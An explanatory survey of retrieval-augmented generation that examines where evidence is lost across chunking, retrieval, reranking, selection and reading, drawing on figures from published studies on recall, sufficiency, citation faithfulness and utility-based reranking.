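# Evidence selection in retrieval-augmented generation: finding the right documents versus using them faithfully

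## How retrieval-augmented generation works and where evidence gets lost

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives passages fetched for a question and answers from them. This supplements the model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it remembers from training, which is limited to its training data and includes no private documents or recent information. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), where they trained a search component and a text generator together over Wikipedia. Searching first and reading second is an older approach, which *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey of search methods, traces to question-answering work of the late 1990s.

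A retrieval-augmented system can find a relevant document and still answer wrongly, or answer correctly without using it. Evidence can be lost at several points between the document collection and the answer, and researchers disagree about where the greatest loss occurs.

### One question through the pipeline

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gives the example question "When was Parasite's director born?" Answering it requires knowing both that Bong Joon-ho directed the film and that he was born in 1969. Questions like this, which require combining facts that are often in different documents, are called multi-hop questions.

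Before anyone asks a question, the system splits its documents into passages. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, split the English Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and put the article's title in front of each. The title helps because a passage separated from its article may no longer name its subject. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, classified the errors of a pipeline they built to resemble those used in industry. One error involved a question about why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage that gave the reason referred only to "the country", and the search missed it.

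The system indexes the passages, storing them in a form it can search quickly. When the question arrives, the retriever searches the whole collection and returns a ranked list called the candidate pool. At this stage, the retriever commonly scores passages in one of two ways.

Keyword retrieval usually means BM25, a formula from the 1990s. It adds up one contribution for every question word that also occurs in the passage:

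score = sum over shared words of log[(N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)] × f(k₁ + 1) / [f + k₁(1 − b + b × l/L)]

N is the number of passages in the collection, n the number that contain the word, f the word's count in this passage, and l/L the passage's length relative to the average, while k₁ and b are constants the builder tunes. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. In a collection of 21 million passages, a word found in 1,000 of them has a weight of about 10, and a word found in a million has a weight of about 3. The other fraction makes each repetition of a word add less than the one before and lowers the scores of long passages. Synonyms of the query's words add nothing to the score.

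Embedding retrieval can match a question to a relevant passage even when they use different words for the same thing. One neural network turns the question into a vector (768 numbers in the system of Karpukhin and colleagues), and another turns each passage into a vector of the same length. A passage's score is the dot product of the two vectors, calculated by multiplying them number by number and adding the results. Training raises the scores of relevant passages, so the system can match a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* to a passage about the actor who played "the villain Sauron". Because a passage's vector does not depend on the question, the system can compute the vectors for all 21 million passages in advance. However, each passage then has to fit into one vector before the question is known.

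The passage that gives Bong's birth year gets no advantage from either score because it mentions neither *Parasite* nor directing. A passage about the film's awards may well rank above it.

A reranker then reorders the pool with a slower and more accurate model, typically a cross-encoder. In *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (Nogueira and Cho, 2019), the language model BERT takes the question and one passage together as a single text and outputs the probability that the passage is relevant. The model can compare every word of the question with every word of the passage, but it needs a fresh run for each pair and can't compute anything in advance. Nogueira and Cho therefore applied it only to the top 1,000 BM25 results. The model also scores each passage on its own, so if five passages name the film's director, all five can outrank the one that says when he was born.

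Evidence selection decides which candidates, or which parts of them, enter the context, the text that the model receives. Often the system just keeps the top five or ten candidates. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *CAR* that a relevant passage can distract the model while one further down the list contains the missing information. A cut-off can also remove evidence the model needs. Leung and colleagues asked their system which of two defendants, H. Price or G. Torres, had received the longer sentence. The retriever had found the passage with Price's eight-year sentence, but the reranker put it below the threshold, and the model answered that Torres's four-year sentence was longer.

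The remaining text goes into a prompt with the question and some instructions. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) use fairly typical instructions, which tell the language model to answer only from the context, reply "NA" if the answer is not there, and list the lines that the answer rests on. The model, called the reader in this role, writes the answer and, in this case, the citation along with it. Other systems add citations afterwards by running a second search for documents that match the finished answer. Many systems also add steps before the search or after the answer, such as the query expansion and fact checking included in Sharma's survey, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025).

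The usual measure of the search stages is recall at k, the share of the gold evidence found among the first k results. Gold evidence is the set of passages that annotators have marked as containing the answer or needed for it. If the first ten results include the passage on who directed *Parasite* but not the one on Bong's birth, recall at 10 is 0.5, but the question can't be answered from those results. Mean recall doesn't show how many questions have this problem, since a mean of 0.5 could mean that half the questions have all their evidence and the rest have none, or that every question has half. Recall also depends on the annotation, because a retriever gets no credit for finding an equally good passage that nobody marked. Karpukhin and colleagues use a looser measure, top-k accuracy, which counts a question as a success if any of the first k passages contains the answer.

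### Five things that "finding the answer" can mean

A passage can be on topic without containing the answer. For example, "*Parasite* won an award in 2019" is about the right film but doesn't give a birth year. A passage like this, which looks relevant but doesn't help, is called a distractor. BM25, embeddings and cross-encoders all measure roughly how on-topic a passage is, so they are likely to rank such distractors near the top of the list.

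A passage can also contain the answer string without giving evidence for the answer, and top-k accuracy still counts it as a success. *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2021) gives an example in which the question is who enforces the Pendleton Act of 1883 and the answer is the United States Civil Service Commission. One of the top three passages contains those words, but only because it says that the man who wrote the act later became the commission's first chairman. The paper also examines a small sample of 20 questions for which at least one of the top three passages contained the answer string. For 30% of these questions, the passages did not support the answer.

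A context is sufficient if someone could work out the answer from all its passages together, without outside knowledge. Neither of the two *Parasite* passages is sufficient alone, but together they are. The answer itself need not appear in the context, since a question about a total may require a sum that no passage states. The reader model can still give a wrong answer when the context is sufficient. Leung and colleagues asked a model which of two companies had reduced its liabilities more. It named the right company, but it added two figures from the context and reported a reduction of $50 million instead of the correct $30 million. The researchers class this as a generation error, not a search error. The context was sufficient, but its passages did not back up the answer, so the answer was not supported.

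Finally, a retrieved document can support an answer without having influenced it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that is asked for the capital of Germany and has a document in its context that says Berlin. The model answers Berlin and cites the document. It may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then cited a document that matched. The output is identical in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. In this sense, a model uses evidence faithfully when changing the evidence would change its answer, so a test of faithfulness has to intervene on the evidence or on the model. The distinction hardly matters for a stable fact like Germany's capital,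 but it matters a great deal when the document is newer than the model's training data.

### Counting the losses

The stages multiply. Call an answer grounded if it is correct and the reader had all the evidence in its context. Then

grounded accuracy = P(pool holds all the evidence) × P(context keeps it, given that the pool holds it) × P(reader answers correctly, given that the context holds it)

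Errors in splitting documents into passages count against the pool of retrieved passages, because the retriever tends to miss a passage that has lost its subject. Experimenters can measure the reader's term separately with an oracle test, which gives the reader the gold evidence directly. "Grounded" here means only that the evidence was available, so the Berlin answer counts whether or not the model relied on the document.

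The model can also answer from memory. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. When no retrieved document contained the answer, the system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly. A system that can only copy from passages would have scored zero. Some of these correct answers may not have come from memory alone, because a document can hold clues to an answer without stating it.

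Some invented numbers show how this works. Out of 100 questions, the pool holds all the evidence for 90. Selection keeps it for 60 of those, and the reader answers 54 of the 60 correctly. For the other 40 questions the model falls back on memory and gets 20% right, which is 8 more. The total is 62. Now make one stage perfect at a time and leave the other rates as they are:

| Stage made perfect | Evidence in pool | Kept in context | Correct from evidence | Correct from memory | Total correct |
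|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 60 | 54 | 8 | 62 |
| Retriever | 100 | 66.7 | 60 | 6.7 | about 67 |
| Selection | 90 | 90 | 81 | 2 | 83 |
| Reader | 90 | 60 | 60 | 8 | 68 |

The bottleneck is the stage where a repair would help most. In this system that is selection, but in another it could be any stage. The product is exact, but the forecasts in the table assume that repairing one stage doesn't affect the others, when in practice it often does. For example, passing more passages to the reader keeps more evidence but also adds text that could distract it.

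Counting the errors each stage causes does not necessarily identify the bottleneck. Of the 38 wrong answers in the example, 8 trace back to the retriever, 24 to selection and 6 to the reader. Repairing the reader would correct all 6 of its errors, but repairing the retriever would correct fewer than 5 of its 8, because the recovered evidence would still have to get through selection, which drops a third of it, and then be used correctly by the reader.

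Leung and colleagues measured how many errors came from each stage of a retrieval-augmented system, then changed the system to reduce them. Their automatic rule attributes a wrong answer to the generator if enough of the gold evidence reached it. If not, the rule attributes the error to the reranker when recall fell between retrieval and reranking, and otherwise to either the retriever or the way the documents were split. The system answered 832 of 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine incorrectly. The rule attributed 28.7% of these errors to splitting, 31.5% to retrieval, 7.1% to reranking and 32.7% to generation, so no single stage dominated. They then split the documents at sentence boundaries, retrieved more passages and passed more of them on. Correct answers rose from 73.3% to 82.8%, and generation now accounted for 53.9% of the remaining errors, though the number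 of generation errors had barely changed (272 before, 288 after). The exact shares deserve some caution because the rule agreed with human annotators on only 57.8% of errors and tended to attribute errors to the generator when people attributed them to the retriever.

Many studies divide the process into only "retrieval" and "reading", so they have to count selection as part of one or the other. If selection counts as retrieval in the invented system, perfect retrieval yields 90 correct answers and perfect reading yields 68. If it counts as reading, perfect reading yields 92 and perfect retrieval yields 67. The stage that appears to limit the system more therefore depends on how selection is classified, even though the system and its errors are the same.

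Published conclusions differ in a similar way. Banerjee and colleagues blame retrieval. Their questions about news articles each need two to four facts, and the top ten passages held at least one needed fact for 82% of questions but all of them for only 19%. Those ten passages went directly to the model that answers, so the cutoff at ten counts as part of retrieval. OpenAI's GPT-5 still answered 60% of a 50-question sample correctly from ten passages. Because that is far more than 19%, many of its correct answers probably came from partial evidence, memory or luck, unless the annotators marked more facts than the questions need. When given every needed article mixed with 20 irrelevant ones, it answered 86% correctly.

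*TaSR-RAG* (2026) presents a system that breaks a question into steps and matches structured facts to each. The paper reaches the opposite conclusion, finding that 64.5% of the errors it examined arose after retrieval and reranking. But it examined only errors where the gold evidence was already in the pool, which excludes cases where the retriever failed to find that evidence.

*Causal Memory Policy* (2026) treats selection as a separate stage. A better model for scoring passages individually raised recall by a few percentage points, while a selector that considered what it had already chosen raised it by tens of percentage points. This suggests that improving selection would help more than improving scoring, although none of the selectors a working system could deploy covered the needed evidence adequately.

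## How much of the needed evidence retrieval finds

A retriever can find most of the facts that a set of questions requires and still miss at least one fact for most of the questions. Suppose a question needs three facts and the search finds each one with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The chance of missing all three is 0.4³, about 6%, so the search finds at least one fact about 94% of the time. The chance of finding all three is only 0.6³, about 22%. To find all three 90% of the time, the search would have to find each fact about 96.5% of the time.

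The facts needed to answer a question are rarely equally easy to find, and this widens the gap between finding at least one passage and finding them all. The question about *Parasite* names the film but not its director, so a search might find the passage on the film 90% of the time and the one on Bong Joon-ho's birth 30% of the time. Average recall is still 0.6, but the search finds at least one passage for 93% of such questions and both for only 27%. If each passage had a 60% chance of being found, the figures would be 84% and 36%. The gap narrows, however, if some questions need only easy-to-find facts and others only hard-to-find ones, because the misses then fall on the same questions.

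### Some of the facts versus all of them

Banerjee and colleagues took their news questions from MultiHop-RAG, a benchmark with 609 articles and 2,255 answerable questions that each draw on more than one article. They cut the articles into 6,296 passages of 256 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and ranked them with an OpenAI embedding model. The top ten passages held at least one gold fact for 82% of questions, but every gold fact for only 19%. For the type the benchmark calls inference questions, they held every gold fact only 8% of the time. Lengthening the list helped slowly, as the top 50 passages held every gold fact for 57% of questions and the top 100 for 71%. Nearly every question had at least one gold fact in the top 100.

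The first 100 results contain all the evidence for 71% of questions, but the ten passages kept from them contain it for only 19%. A perfect selector could raise that 19% to 71% without any change to the retriever, since no question needs more than four facts, which fit in ten passages. For the other 29% of questions, reordering the 100 results would not be enough because some of the evidence is not among them.

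Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, found a similar gap on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, and showed that its size depends on the kind of question. They tested 50 comparison questions, which name both things being compared, and 50 "bridge" questions, where one article leads to another that the question may not name. The top three retrieved passages covered both needed articles for 86% of the comparison questions but only 22% of the bridge questions.

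The system could then add up to two more passages from articles that a graph of extracted facts linked to names in the question. The share of bridge questions with complete evidence rose from 22% to 46%, and average accuracy across four inexpensive models rose from 48.5% to 65.5%. Comparison questions, which had little evidence missing, gained one point. When the system used the same graph only to restate facts from passages it had already found, accuracy on bridge questions rose by just two points, so the improvement seems to come from the new evidence.

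The size of the improvement fits this explanation. Before the change, the models answered 97.7% of bridge questions correctly when the evidence was complete and 34.6% when it was not. After the change, the evidence was complete for 46% of questions. If the two earlier rates still held, accuracy would be 63.6%, close to the 65.5% that Jonah and colleagues observed. With 50 questions, the exact numbers are uncertain, but all four models improved.

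### What missing facts cost the reader

Banerjee and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, as well as GPT-5, on their 50-question sample and varied the number of retrieved passages. The table shows how often the text contained all the evidence and how often each model answered correctly. The last row is for the comparison text, which is about 58,000 tokens long and always includes the gold articles.

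| Text given to the model | All gold facts present | GPT-5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 passages | 14% | 58% | 42% | 38% |
| 10 passages | 28% | 60% | 48% | 44% |
| 25 passages | 44% | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| 50 passages | 58% | 72% | 70% | 64% |
| 100 passages | 64% | 76% | 68% | 62% |
| 200 passages | 90% | 76% | 74% | 66% |
| All gold articles plus 20 others | 100% | 86% | 82% | 78% |

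With ten retrieved passages, the models scored 26 to 34 points lower than when the gold articles were guaranteed to be included. Retrieving more passages made up much of the difference. These scores measure only the answer, though, and far fewer responses also cited every line they needed.

But accuracy does not rise at the same rate as evidence coverage. When the number of passages increased from 10 to 200, the share of questions with complete evidence more than tripled, while GPT-5's score rose by 16 points. One reason is that with 10 passages, GPT-5 already answered at least 32% of the questions correctly despite missing at least one gold fact.

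This experiment cannot establish the claim in the paper's title, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*. The retriever had to search all 609 articles, while the comparison text came from a small set that was certain to include the right ones. The difference in scores therefore combines the effects of missing the right articles, missing the right passages within them, and any difficulty of reading disconnected fragments. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge this and propose testing the retriever on the same small set of articles.

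The sample is also small, so a score of 60% on its 50 questions has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14 points in either direction. It is more certain that models do better with the gold articles than how much better they do, because three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) also improved with the gold articles on 200 questions.

One of those models, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, is a counterexample to the title. When instructed to cite lines, it answered 28.5% of questions correctly with either ten or 200 passages, although the 200 would have held all the evidence for most questions if coverage was similar to that in the table. With the gold articles, it scored 48% under the same instructions. When it only had to answer, its score rose from 43.5% with ten passages to 51% with 200, still far below the 75.5% it reached with the gold articles.

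The experiment also used a fairly basic search, with one embedding model for all the reader tests and no keyword search, reranking or rewriting of the question. Better queries alone can recover some of the missing evidence. In *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026), tracking which parts of a question were still open reduced the number of wrong answers with unretrieved evidence from 382 to 234 on 1,000 multi-hop questions, using the same retriever. Total errors fell by a smaller proportion. The experiment supports calling retrieval the bottleneck when strong models read the top few results of a plain embedding search, but it doesn't establish that this would hold with a better search or a weaker reader.

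### When a passage loses its document

Answering some questions requires knowing which document a passage comes from. A user might ask which evaluation metrics Smith and colleagues used, but the paragraph that lists the metrics may mention neither Smith nor the paper's title.

Banerjee and colleagues tested this with QASPER-MP, which adapts an existing set of expert-annotated questions about language-processing papers. They put each paper among ten others and added a cue to the question, either an author's surname or two to three words from the title. Five models answered 50 questions, either from all eleven papers in full or from three paragraphs that the retriever picked from them. Both conditions used the same pool of documents, unlike in the news experiment.

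GPT-5 graded the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. On the 38 answerable questions, the models scored 0.59 to 0.70 with the full papers and 0.51 to 0.57 with the better of two ways of presenting the retrieved paragraphs. When the paragraphs came as a plain list, the models called 24% to 40% of the answerable questions unanswerable, compared with 13% to 18% with the full papers. Refusing is reasonable when the three retrieved paragraphs lack the needed evidence, though it leaves the user without an answer.

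The average score hid this problem because the other 12 questions were unanswerable, so when a search failed and the model refused to answer, the refusal counted as correct. Over all 50 questions, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.60 with the full papers and 0.59 with the plain list of paragraphs. With the list instead of the full papers, its score fell from 0.59 to 0.51 on the answerable questions and rose from 0.58 to 0.83 on the unanswerable ones.

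Three paragraphs is a tight limit, so this comparison can't separate lost document identity from an early cut-off. A second experiment does so more directly. Banerjee and colleagues had the retriever search about 281 papers for the top ten paragraphs, then rebuilt the index with each paper's title in front of every paragraph, much as Karpukhin and colleagues had done with Wikipedia in 2020. The models received the paragraphs in the same form as before, so only the ranking changed. On 200 questions, the share with complete evidence rose from 43.5% to 61%, and the share of gold paragraphs found rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. (The first pair is higher perhaps because it includes unanswerable questions, which have no gold evidence to miss.)

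Adding titles also improved answers. GPT-5's score on answerable questions rose from 0.47 to 0.61, and refusals fell by 5 to 9 percentage points across the five models. Depending on the model, the gap to the full-paper score shrank by about 40% to 70%. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the loss of surrounding text, such as definitions and earlier references. That is plausible, but missing paragraphs could explain much of it, since 39% of the questions still lacked some of their evidence even with titles.

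### Whether better retrieval predicts better answers

If missing evidence limits a system's answers, a better retriever should improve them. Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, looked for this relationship in systems that write reports and other long answers. One of their benchmarks has 19 report requests over more than 10 million news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian, and another has 55 shorter questions over web pages. For each request or question, human assessors had listed the separate pieces of information, called nuggets, that a good answer should contain.

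The researchers built 15 search systems from five retrievers, each used alone or with one of two rerankers, and connected them to four answering pipelines that use the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Their main retrieval score credits each document for the nuggets it contains, with less credit for lower-ranked documents and for nuggets already found in a higher-ranked one. They scored each answer by the share of nuggets it included with a citation to a supporting document.

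For individual topics, the correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.56, so retrieval accounted for 7% to 31% of the variation in answers. Even this may overstate retrieval's effect, since some topics are probably easier for both the retriever and the writer. Samuel and colleagues called the correlations strong in an April 2026 version of the paper and moderate in the published one.

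In the simplest pipeline, which searches once with the user's own request, the relationship was much stronger when results were averaged over topics to compare whole search systems. On the news reports, the correlation was 0.81. Keyword search alone had a retrieval score of 0.35 and led to answers that covered 45% of the nuggets, compared with 0.72 and 57% for the highest-scoring search system. The correlation fell to 0.49 for a pipeline that searches with three queries, 0.46 for one that writes ten, and 0.29 for one that searches repeatedly. With only 15 systems, these three correlations are not statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.51.

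The weak correlations don't necessarily mean that retrieval matters less in the more complex pipelines. Samuel and colleagues scored each search system on the user's original request, but these pipelines also write their own queries, so they may hardly have relied on the search that was scored. The researchers count query writing as part of generation, and so conclude that generation has become partly independent of retrieval. Someone who counts it as part of retrieval would say that they should have scored the results of the pipelines' own queries too.

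What the retrieval score measures also matters. When Samuel and colleagues scored documents for relevance instead of nuggets, the topic-level correlation on the news reports dropped to between −0.02 and 0.14. Ten relevant articles can repeat the same facts, which raises the relevance score without improving the report. On the shorter web questions, where one good document is often enough, the correlation for relevance was still about 0.3.

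On medical questions, by contrast, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) found in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* that changing the retriever usually moved scores by only one or two points, and that the choice of model mattered more. They tested five open-weight models from 2024, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on ten sets of questions. The models answered with no retrieval or with the top five documents from one of four retrievers, which searched PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks or one of two collections of consumer health answers. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest in the abstract that the main bottleneck is the models' limited ability to use the evidence.

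Answers to open-ended questions were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. Averaged over seven datasets, the largest gain from any document collection was 1.2 points out of 100. But on BioASQ, whose questions experts wrote from the PubMed literature, searching PubMed raised the score of Llama 3.1 70B from 21.9 to 29.0. Retrieval helped most where the collection was most likely to contain the answer. ROUGE-L can also give a correct answer a low score if its wording differs from the reference.

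On multiple-choice medical exams, retrieval often lowered accuracy. Mistral 7B answered 75.7% of these questions correctly from memory and between 68.6% and 72.3% with retrieved documents, depending on the collection. Retrieval has less room to help when a model already answers most questions correctly. Only 24.3% of Mistral's answers from memory were wrong, so retrieval would have to correct wrong answers at about three times the rate at which it spoiled right ones just to keep accuracy the same. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in checking biomedical claims, where PubMed abstracts helped models if they matched the evidence a claim needed and distracted the models if they didn't.

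None of these results shows whether the five documents contained the answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues controlled for that in a smaller test of 100 yes/no/maybe research questions for which a language model had judged every retriever's results sufficient. With documents from BM25, the keyword formula, Llama 3.1 70B improved from 41% to 66%, while Qwen2.5 72B fell from 38% to 35%. The two models are about the same size and read the same documents, so the difference must come from the models themselves. This comparison is the best evidence for the paper's conclusion.

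This evidence is still limited. Random guessing among three answers would score 33%, so Qwen2.5 72B was close to chance with or without the documents. After the researchers mixed in 20 unrelated documents, every model did worse than with no documents, and most scores fell below 33%. Misreading alone would not obviously push a model below chance, so a habit of answering "maybe" or a problem with the answer format may have contributed. The researchers acknowledge in their conclusion that the experiments do not directly measure how models use evidence.

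The studies' results differ partly because their scoring rules treat answers from memory differently. On the medical exams, an answer from memory counts in full, and the models could already answer most of the questions that way. In the main tests by Samuel and colleagues, a piece of information counts only if the answer cites a document that contains it, which ties the score to retrieval. When they switched to a scorer that ignores citations, the correlation for the simplest pipeline fell from 0.81 to 0.68. They also tested writing articles from videos of well-known events, again without requiring citations. There, better retrieval went with slightly lower coverage (a correlation of −0.58) but higher factual accuracy (0.65). Coverage was between 87% and 91% with every search system, probably because the model could describe the events from memory.

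## Reranking passages by relevance and by usefulness

A retriever's first 100 results often contain all the needed evidence when the first ten do not. A reranker can move some of the missing evidence into the top ten. Most rerankers score relevance, meaning how well a passage matches the question. Some newer ones are designed to estimate whether the passage would improve the reader model's answer.

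### One passage, two passages or a list

A pointwise reranker scores each passage separately. Cross-encoders work this way, as do language models asked whether a single passage is relevant to the question. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues, 2025) gives a common scoring rule for these language models. The score is 1 + p(Yes) if the model outputs "Yes" and 1 − p(No) if it outputs "No", where p is the probability the model assigned to that word. Scores therefore range from near 0 for a confident no to near 2 for a confident yes. Another method scores a passage by the probability the model assigns to the question given that passage. The order of the candidates hardly matters, but scores must be comparable across separate runs. A model that tends to score long passages too high will misplace them.

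A pairwise reranker takes a question and two passages and returns the more relevant passage. If it compares every pair, a passage's score is its number of wins plus half a point for each tie. A sorting algorithm needs far fewer comparisons, but it assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. *Rank-K* (2025) points out that this may not hold, in which case the final order depends on which pairs the algorithm compared. *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (2025) found that quicksort needed 44% fewer model runs than heapsort when the system sent comparisons two at a time. Quicksort compares many passages with the same one, so it doesn't have to wait for each result before starting the next comparison.

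A listwise reranker reads many passages at once and returns their labels in ranked order. Because a long list may not fit into one run, the system usually slides a window over it. For example, it sorts the last 20 passages, moves up ten places and sorts again, carrying the best passages towards the top. *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (2025) describes two alternatives, tournaments between groups of passages and a "setwise" format that extends pairwise comparison to more than two passages per run. Listwise rerankers are the most sensitive to the order of the input passages, and they sometimes leave a passage out of their output.

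| Method | Input to each run | Output | Runs for n candidates | Runs for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Question, one passage | A score | n | 100 |
| Pairwise, all pairs | Question, two passages | The better passage | n(n − 1)/2 | 4,950 |
| Pairwise, sorting | Question, two passages | The better passage | about n log₂ n | about 660 |
| Listwise, windows of 20 moving by 10 | Question, 20 passages | An ordered list | about n/10 | 9 |

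Listwise reranking can require more computation than pointwise scoring despite using fewer runs, because each run is longer. In the listwise example, the model reads 180 passages over nine runs because the windows overlap, while pointwise scoring reads 100. *Likert or Not* (2025) estimated that its quicksort-based listwise method used about 3.4 times as many tokens as pointwise scoring.

Researchers usually measure a ranking with nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). It divides each passage's relevance grade by log₂(rank + 1), so a passage in third place counts half as much as it would in first. It then adds up the results and divides by the total for the best possible order. nDCG@10 does this for the top ten passages. In *CFDA at TREC 2025 Retrieval-Augmented Generation Track (RAG)*, Wu, Ko and colleagues reranked the top 50 results of a search pipeline built for TREC, an annual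 evaluation of search systems. A small cross-encoder raised nDCG@10 from 0.521 to 0.557, and ColBERT raised it to 0.593. ColBERT stores a vector for every token of a passage, so it can match individual words to the question and still compute the passage vectors in advance.

How a reranker compares passages seems to matter less than the model and its training. When Song and colleagues reranked the top ten BM25 results on three datasets, the best and worst methods were both pointwise. A cross-encoder trained on relevance labels raised average nDCG@5 from 0.302 to 0.393, while asking a language model for a yes-or-no relevance judgment on each passage lowered it to 0.135. Listwise prompting left it at 0.302. Larger models help more on some datasets than on others. When Abdallah and colleagues replaced the base version of the pointwise reranker MonoT5 with a 3-billion-parameter version, nDCG@10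 rose by only 0.01 on a web-search benchmark, but by 0.08 on questions about COVID-19 research.

### From relevance to usefulness

All of these scores measure how well a passage matches the question, but a passage can match well without helping the reader. In *Uplift-RAG*, Qu, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B which country Germany invaded first in the First World War. It correctly answered Belgium from memory, but answered Russia when given five passages chosen by an earlier reranker. All five were about the start of the war, and three mentioned the invasion of Belgium, but two mentioned that Germany had declared war on Russia.

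The utility of a passage measures this kind of effect:

utility = score of the answer with the passage − score of the answer without any passage

If answers are graded only as right or wrong, a passage's utility is 1 when it corrects a wrong answer, −1 when it makes a right answer wrong, and 0 when it makes no difference. To estimate utility, an experimenter runs the reader model once with the question alone and once with each passage added separately (11 runs for ten passages), then compares each answer with a reference answer.

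An earlier method, eRAG, used the first term without the subtraction. In *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Salemi and Zamani (2024) ran the reader on each passage alone and used its answer's score as the passage's label. They combined the labels into a score for the whole list and checked whether higher-scoring lists led to better answers when the reader received all 50 passages. They measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. On Natural Questions with keyword search, the highest tau for eRAG was 0.53. It was 0.36 for labels based only on whether the passage contained the answer string, 0.22 for human relevance labels and 0.06 for relevance labels from a language model.

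Part of eRAG's advantage probably comes from using the same reader to label the passages and to answer from the full list. If the reader can answer a question without the passages, most passages get a good label and the reader is also likely to answer correctly from the full list, so the agreement partly reflects how easy the question is. The reader was a T5 model with only 60 million parameters that processes each passage separately before combining them, much as eRAG does. When Salemi and Zamani put all the passages into a single prompt instead, the agreement was slightly lower.

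Subtracting the answer without passages removes the credit for what the reader already knows. But a working system has no reference answer, so it has to predict utility. Qu and colleagues measured the utility of retrieved passages on training questions and used it to train a small reranker, called Uplift-RAG, with three objectives:

- Classify each passage by whether its utility is positive.
- Score the more useful passage of any pair higher.
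- Match a target distribution over the whole list, in which each passage's share is proportional to e raised to its utility. Utilities of 1, 0 and −1 give shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

For a new question, the reranker scores the top ten results and keeps those whose predicted probability of being useful is above 0.5. It may keep none. The table shows the percentage of questions for which Llama 3 8B gave exactly the reference answer. DPA-RAG is an earlier reranker that also learns from the reader's preferences.

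| Passages given to the reader | WebQuestions | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6 | 22.4 | 55.3 |
| Top five from the retriever | 17.3 | 36.0 | 58.7 |
| Chosen by DPA-RAG | 19.3 | 36.8 | 60.6 |
| Chosen by Uplift-RAG | 23.5 | 37.1 | 61.3 |
| Chosen by measured utility | 35.4 | 51.9 | 73.3 |

Uplift-RAG's lead over DPA-RAG is less than one point on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. It is larger on WebQuestions, where retrieved passages did more harm than good, so being able to leave them out was valuable. The reduction in text is clearer. Uplift-RAG kept an average of 1.6 passages on Natural Questions and 0.8 on TriviaQA, which took about a third and a sixth as many tokens as five passages.

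Judging by the last row, better selection could add another 12 to 15 points, but this overstates what a real reranker could achieve, because measuring utility requires the reference answer. When the reader already answers correctly without passages, no passage has positive utility, so this method supplies none and the answer stays correct. A real reranker can't be sure which questions those are.

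### Why usefulness is hard to estimate

A passage's usefulness can depend on which model reads it. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured utility separately for Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. On Natural Questions, Qwen3 32B answered 34.5% of questions correctly without passages and 64.1% with the top 20 results. Its accuracy rose to 78.4% when it was given only the passages among those 20 that had positive utility for it, compared with 73.6% for passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. The 78.4% is also an upper bound, because selecting those passages requires the reference answers.

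On average, about half of the passages that annotators marked as relevant in Natural Questions and in a set of Bing queries had positive utility. The other labels may still be correct, because even a perfect passage has zero utility when the model can already answer the question without it. Qwen3 32B could already answer about a third of Natural Questions. A passage with zero utility can still matter to a user who wants a source to check.

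Some of the rest may come from how hard the passages are to read. Among the human-marked passages, Zhang and colleagues found that those with positive utility had lower perplexity than the others, meaning that their wording was more predictable to the model. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that models make better use of text that is easier for them to process.

Each model also did best with its own useful passages, next best with the human-marked ones and worst with those selected for a different model. This ranking could arise even if every model read equally well. If one model already knows an answer, its set of useful passages for that question is empty, and a second model that doesn't know the answer gets no help from that set. Qu and colleagues tested Llama models of 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters and found that passages selected for the larger models did not work well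 for the smaller ones, because the larger models often needed none. A reranker trained for one reader may therefore need retraining when the builder replaces that reader with a stronger one.

Models are not good at identifying which passages are useful to them either. When Zhang and colleagues asked each model to do this, the best method reached an F1 of only 50 to 54 out of 100. (F1 is high only if most of the chosen passages are useful and most of the useful ones are chosen.) Each model also answered best with passages chosen by a stronger model, which suggests that the models' judgments captured general usefulness and missed much of what made a passage useful to the particular model answering.

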